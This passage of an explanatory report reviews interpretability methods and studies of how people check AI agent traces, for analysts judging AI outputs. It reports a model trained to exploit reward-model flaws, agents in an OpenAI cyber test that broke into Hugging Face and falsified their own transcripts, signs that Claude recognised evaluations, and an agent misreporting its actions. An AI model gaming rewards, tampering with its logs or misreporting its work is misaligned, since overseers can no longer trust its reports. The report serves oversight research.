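Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had given a hidden motive. The model had learned about supposed flaws in the software that scores AI answers, and it exploited them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent acting as auditor tried to find the common cause of this odd behavior. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other tools for examining the model.

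Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a test closer to the hint test, asking whether the description can show if a misleading hint caused a model's wrong answer. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, 30 questions with a black square marking the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. To establish the hint's effect, they reran that question without it. They also changed the method by feeding in activations from many layers and earlier positions, and by penalizing false claims near the end of training. These changes improved results on most of their tests, but not on the hint test.

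One explanation they consider is that activations hold little information about what the model would have done with a different input. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several ways of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior. Whether claim 4 depends on the address filings is this kind of question, and an analyst can answer it more directly with a replay.

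Another of their results suggests that the benefit may depend on the reader. Qwen3-8B identified a writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the essay alone. For some questions, an agency might learn more by giving the log to a better reader than by examining the computation inside the model.

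### Reading single neurons

Attribution graphs need a stand-in because researchers long believed that the model's own units, called neurons, were too difficult to interpret. Each neuron sits inside a layer and adds a fixed pattern to the activations when it is active. A single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated inputs.

Two papers challenged that belief in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced influence directly through neurons and found that they needed no more neurons than they would have needed learned features. In October, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found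 only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of one of the Gospels. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron seems to respond to unrelated things, but its contribution is consistent. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, though these generally represented related concepts.

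A model can be hard to trace even when its individual neurons are easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons are sparse, meaning that a few account for most of the computation at any moment. But a blogger reports in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) that the paper's sparsity figures all come from one model. The blogger tested 23 others and found that in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone tracing an answer through the largest model would therefore have many more neurons to follow.

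These studies used models that anyone can download. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a forum post otherwise favorable to the neuron research, notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

### What an analyst can use today

An agency that uses a model through a provider's service normally receives text but not activations, so only the provider can examine the computation. To do this work itself, the agency needs the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. In practice, that means running a downloadable model on its own computers or making an unusual arrangement with a developer.

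An agency that has the model's weights can use several tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished verbalizers for some open models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that a verbalizer still works after the underlying model is lightly retrained, and that quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model they tested. This robustness would suit an agency that has adapted an open model to its own documents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a simpler tool in *Circuits Updates*, the J++ lens, which uses one fixed calculation per layer to read out the concepts a model is representing. They also provide a public demonstration, but an analyst could not safely enter case material into it.

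The costs differ by method:

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Attribution graph | A trained stand-in for the model, then a few hours of a specialist's time for even a short prompt |
| Training a verbalizer for a 27-billion-parameter model | A day and a half on 16 high-end AI chips, after preparatory training |
| Running a verbalizer | About 500 tokens of description for every token examined |

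At that rate, describing every token of a 3,000-token input would produce 1.5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and a long agent run can easily exceed that. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the work by averaging activations over a stretch of text. Averaging helped them detect invented facts that filled a whole passage, but it hid information concentrated at a single token.

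The likely user is therefore a technical specialist who investigates a suspicious output and reports to the analyst. The auditing experiment used AI agents as auditors, and Bazzani and Mossing had AI judges interpret the descriptions, so neither study measured whether a police or intelligence analyst would reach better conclusions. Heat maps and feature contributions helped people little, which is a reason not to assume that these descriptions would help analysts. A fluent sentence about what a model was "thinking" may also persuade people more than a heat map does.

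Developers have become more selective about what they try to explain. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had aimed to understand neural networks fully. Explaining the mechanisms completely has proved difficult. Translating activations into text is easier, and Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Lindsey considers the work increasingly urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

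### Internal evidence or a record of the run

Some people regard the model's computation as the only real explanation, since everything else is either a record of what happened around the model or more text from it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) argues for looking inside the model, based on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used. They found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and their report contains no analysis of its activations.

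This is a good argument against relying on records that an agent can edit, but a weaker one against records in general, because software can keep a log that the agent can't access. Henry also quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Henry acknowledges that the tools for reading a model's internals are still young and that most of them struggle with long agent runs.

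An ordinary log of questions and answers does not always show why a model gave a particular answer. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's internal computation suggested that it had inferred from slight cues that the user was not a native English speaker, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples.

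Internal evidence could also affect how an agency tests a tool before buying it. Anthropic found signs in the descriptions that Claude recognized a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, an agency's trial may poorly predict how the model will behave in later use. Šekrst and Geld caution that the descriptions might reflect artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

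For most reviews of a single answer, though, the record of the run is more useful. In the two-firms case, the software discarded the resignation notice before it reached the model, so the model's activations could not reveal the omission. In the rigged-tool case, a reviewer could find the conflict by comparing two lines of the log, which showed that the tool returned 492 and the model answered 491. The internal evidence only explained how the conflict arose. Even with a perfect account of how the model reached claim 4, the analyst would still have to judge whether a shared director and address are good evidence of common control.

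The two kinds of evidence work best in sequence. Suppose a specialist reads the activations and finds repeated references to foreign ownership at D's surname, although none of the five records mentions it. This is only a lead, and the specialist's description of the activations may be wrong, but the reviewer can test it by replaying the run with a different surname in the stored records.

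## Presenting a long record so that reviewers find errors

A record of a run is useful only if somebody can find the faulty step. The log of the two-firms case is short, but an agent that works for an hour can leave hundreds of entries, most of them irrelevant to the answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 1,177 steps from 96 tasks that agents carried out on websites. Only about a quarter of the steps contained information a person would need in order to check the answer. The others included loading home pages, scrolling and unsuccessful searches.

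In 72% of the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyzed, the record contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A person reviewing the same record might have caught the mistake, but only if they read the lines containing the contradiction.

A summary is quicker to read, but it can hide the faulty step. For example, an agent that can't find the price of a child's ticket might guess it. The summary "compared annual passes with daily tickets" would be true but omit the guess.

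### Three studies of one agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Magentic-UI displays a text list of every action, with summaries of groups of actions and a series of screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

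In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. The table counts the results that person and agent reached together:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Compare annual passes with daily tickets at an aquarium for a family of four | 12 | 10 |

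The most common problem in the aquarium task, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to look at the right moment.

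The one failure in the pizza task had a different cause. The participant had also ordered garlic puffs and fries, and the agent's written account in the trace listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the browser, which was better evidence, showed only two items in the cart.

These rates show that people can miss a small mistake that changes the answer, even with the whole trace in front of them. The rates do not measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors.

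Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then asked 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before, to judge answers from finished runs. They compared three ways of summarizing the trace:

- A flowchart showed the main actions in order.
- A text with citations explained the answer and briefly described the process. Clicking an underlined phrase opened the relevant screenshot.
- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, each checked or unchecked, and the assumptions the agent had made.

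| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

These differences are weak evidence about the summaries themselves. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been more obvious. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments. Participants spent over two minutes longer with the specification than with either alternative and went back to the original trace more often. The extra time and checking may have helped as much as the list did. The runs came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current agents may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

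For the last study, the researchers built a display that combined the specification with the full trace. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark that it had found too little information, and a red cross that it had found something that contradicted the requirement. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers by GPT-5, four with this display and four with the original one. Both displays had the same number of right and wrong answers.

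| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when the participant recognized a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when the participant missed a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

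Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. When participants recognized a wrong answer, they took 41.2 seconds less with the new display, and the standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds. Dividing gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The confidence interval for that time saving includes zero, so the saving could be due to chance. Across all answers, the saving was only about 12 seconds. The increase in confidence is the clearest effect in the table, but its interval barely excludes zero.

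The reported averages imply that participants recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that participants rejected when they used the original display. With the new display, participants felt surer of the wrong answers they accepted. For an analyst, that could be worse than no change, because a confident analyst is less likely to ask a colleague to check.

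The green check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers made the annotations by hand and followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a check mark even when the trace wrongly described it as met. Participants could also use the web freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have made their accuracy similar with both displays.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

In the comparison of summaries, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they might have followed a similar process. Zhang and colleagues observed the same habit in their study, where some participants accepted the answer after checking that the agent had taken the expected actions, but not whether it had carried them out correctly.

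A flowchart of the two-firms case would make this mistake likely. Its steps might be "search register, rank records, compare directors and addresses, draw conclusion". An experienced analyst would probably approve that plan, but the flowchart omits the problems, which are the age of record 2, the seven discarded records and the missing information about shareholders.

Process descriptions can still reveal that a step is missing. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the people who wrote certain reviews had children. Others felt lost with the specification because it separated the evidence from the order of events. Process descriptions seem to help more with steps the agent skipped than with steps it did badly.

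A list of assumptions helps because it shows choices that the agent made without asking. A reader who knows where the family lives can easily correct the entry "The family does not live in Washington", but would find the same assumption hard to notice inside a calculation. Listing missing information also helps, since an entry such as "Youth price: not found" prevents a reader from mistaking an estimate for a published price. One participant ranked the specification first because it alone showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other summaries made the results seem more certain than the evidence justified.

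A larger experiment supports drawing attention to assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI tool produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, what-if questions about changing a step, both, or neither. The questions about assumptions did the most to reduce overreliance (accepting wrong AI output) and did not increase mental load, but participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

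Participants in that experiment had to answer the questions before continuing, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants could ignore the list. A list of assumptions may therefore help reviewers less than a question about those assumptions.

### Generating the account from the trace

A person can't write a specification by hand for every run. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, developed a way to produce something similar automatically:

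1. A language model divides the user's request into requirements, such as "establish who owns Firm B".
2. For each step and requirement, the model judges whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled. It also looks for supporting evidence in the agent's own text and in the results its tools returned. Each judgment has to point to a specific place in the trace.
3. Ordinary software discards judgments with unsuitable pointers and labels the remaining combinations.
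4. A language model turns the resulting report into a short narrative and may use nothing else.

The labels show where an agent's behavior and its evidence disagree. Four of the eight could apply to an investigation like the two-firms case:

| Does the agent treat the point as settled? | Evidence in the trace | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A tool's result | Externally grounded | D is a director of Firm A |
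| Yes | None | Ungrounded | The firms are under common control |
| No | A tool's result | Missed external evidence | A search returned Firm B's shareholders, but the agent still treats ownership as unknown |
| No | None | Genuine gap | The agent reports that it could not find out who owns Firm B |

None of the labels covers contrary evidence. If the software accepts the old appointment notice as support for the claim that D sits on Firm B's board, the claim counts as grounded even when the resignation notice is also in the trace.

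To test the method, Vineis and colleagues had people reconstruct the correct report for 32 traces. The method reproduced about 82% of the entries, compared with 6% for a language model that filled in the same form in one go. One wrong detail made a whole entry wrong, so the language model's reports could score 6% even if much of their content was true. Human raters gave a positive overall rating to 97% of the method's narratives and 31% of those that a model wrote directly from the trace.

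Their results also give reason for caution about having an AI judge approve such narratives. A person and a language model both rated the overall quality of 23 directly written narratives. The person approved 22% of them, and the model approved 83%. The model seems to have rated fluent accounts too highly.

Vineis and colleagues had raters judge the explanations rather than look for wrong answers, so they did not test whether readers of the narratives find more errors. A narrative can also match the trace closely and still mislead if the trace is incomplete.

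### Why some displays helped more

VibeTrace, a different display introduced in *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), produced much better results. It draws a coding agent's run as a network of actions, with larger symbols for actions that took longer and red for those that failed. The researchers collected 10 traces from real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question for each about what had happened, where an error was or what had caused it. Twenty participants with experience of coding agents each answered five questions using VibeTrace and five using the text log of an existing coding tool. They answered 95% correctly with VibeTrace, in an average of 44.0 seconds, and 76% correctly with the log, in an average of 99.7 seconds.

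In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also found that a diagram helped. They had 125 students check short AI-written solutions to school math problems. Students who saw the steps as an interactive diagram located the faulty step more often than those who read plain text, but they were not significantly faster.

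Zhang and colleagues tested their own display, HANSEL, with 14 people. The display selects the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the same search terms and filters, so a reviewer can see, for example, that the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. When participants reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL, compared with 168 with a display that showed source links and the full trace. Their confidence was also higher with HANSEL, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 4.8, but the gain in accuracy was not significant.

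| Study | People | What they had to do | Correct with the plainer display | Correct with the new display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, last study | 12 | Decide whether an agent's answer was right | 73% | 77% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | Submit the right answer, correcting the agent if necessary | 75% | 82% |
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | Answer a multiple-choice question about a trace | 76% | 95% |
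| Zhou and colleagues | 125 | Locate the faulty step in a math solution | 66% | 85% |

The type of question probably explains much of the difference. A VibeTrace participant knew what to look for, and the answer was somewhere in the trace. Someone deciding whether an agent's answer is right doesn't know whether there is an error, and the evidence may be on a website the agent never opened. VibeTrace also highlights actions that the software recorded as failures. In the two-firms case, every component worked as intended, so VibeTrace would highlight nothing.

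Even a real failure may not matter. One VibeTrace user found three red actions in a long run. In the first, a search tool temporarily refused requests, which had no effect on the rest of the run. The other two prevented the agent from saving its work as a web page.

With the math problems, readers could also check everything on the screen, because each box in the diagram contained a value that a student could recalculate. A box labeled "searched register" contains no such value, so the reader has to open the results to find out whether the search was good. This may be why a diagram helped the students while the flowchart of an agent's actions had the worst results.

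The table uses the harder test of locating the faulty step because nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error, so a student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90% without reading any of them. The studies also used different comparison displays. VibeTrace was compared with a plain text log, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' original display already had summaries and screenshots, which left less room for improvement.

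Experience with agents does not explain the pattern, since both of those studies recruited people with that experience. Knowledge of the subject might matter more. An analyst who works with company registers should know that a list of directors does not establish ownership, but none of these studies tested intelligence or police analysts.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which display works. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people check short pieces of AI reasoning in six formats, some with an error that the researchers had inserted:

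| Format | Chosen as the favorite | Located the inserted error | Saw an error in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

The other three formats were less popular, and none beat plain text on either test. This result appears to conflict with the success of the math diagram, possibly because Zhou and colleagues changed only the layout, whereas a plan adds text that can be correct even when the steps are wrong. The reasoning in Lim and colleagues' study averaged fewer than four steps, so plain text may work less well for a long run.

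### A display for the two-firms case

These studies give some support for an overview that links to the full record. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies asked for one. Yan and colleagues' expert users typically started with a specific question, used the overview to find the relevant part of the run, and then read the details. The overview should not replace the record, because software that selects evidence makes mistakes. HANSEL, for example, missed 14% of the pages that people had marked as necessary. Where possible, the overview should link to a tool's output rather than the agent's description of it, which was wrong in the pizza task.

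None of the studies tested the order of the entries. One participant suggested highlighting unverified requirements and listing the most important assumptions first. For the two-firms case, the overview might look like this:

| Entry | Where the link leads |
|---|---|
| Not found: who owns either firm | The search terms and the names of the registers searched |
| Assumed: D is still on Firm B's board | Record 2, with its date three years ago |
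| Not passed to the model: seven search results | The full list, including the resignation notice |
| Found: D is a director of Firm A | Record 1 |
| Found: the firms share an address | Records 3 and 4 |

The linked record should stay in chronological order. Some participants found the text with citations hard to follow because they could not tell where each event fitted into the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also reports that the step people pick as decisive often comes after a false belief first enters a plan or a list of facts. A reviewer who finds a suspicious claim should therefore be able to jump to its first appearance.

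The entry for the seven discarded results lets reviewers see more than the path the agent took. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies asked to see alternative paths and sources the agent had not used. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that people who saw a language model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when its own guess was wrong than people who saw no arguments. This suggests that seeing the other side helps, but the finding was exploratory and concerned arguments, not discarded documents. If a run had hundreds of discarded results, the display would also need to put some first, such as those that name D.

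Analysts could also write down their own view before they open the tool's answer. Matschak and colleagues suggested this for explanations of predictions, but none of the trace studies tested it. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think critically about an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

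In the two-firms case, the analyst might note that showing common control would require current shareholder lists for both firms. The analyst would then notice that the lists were missing even if the tool's own requirements did not mention shareholders. An AI tool that omits ownership from its answer may also omit it from the requirements, so a list the analyst has already written is a more independent check. Writing the list takes a minute or two, which is too long for each of 200 alerts but reasonable for an answer going into a finished report.
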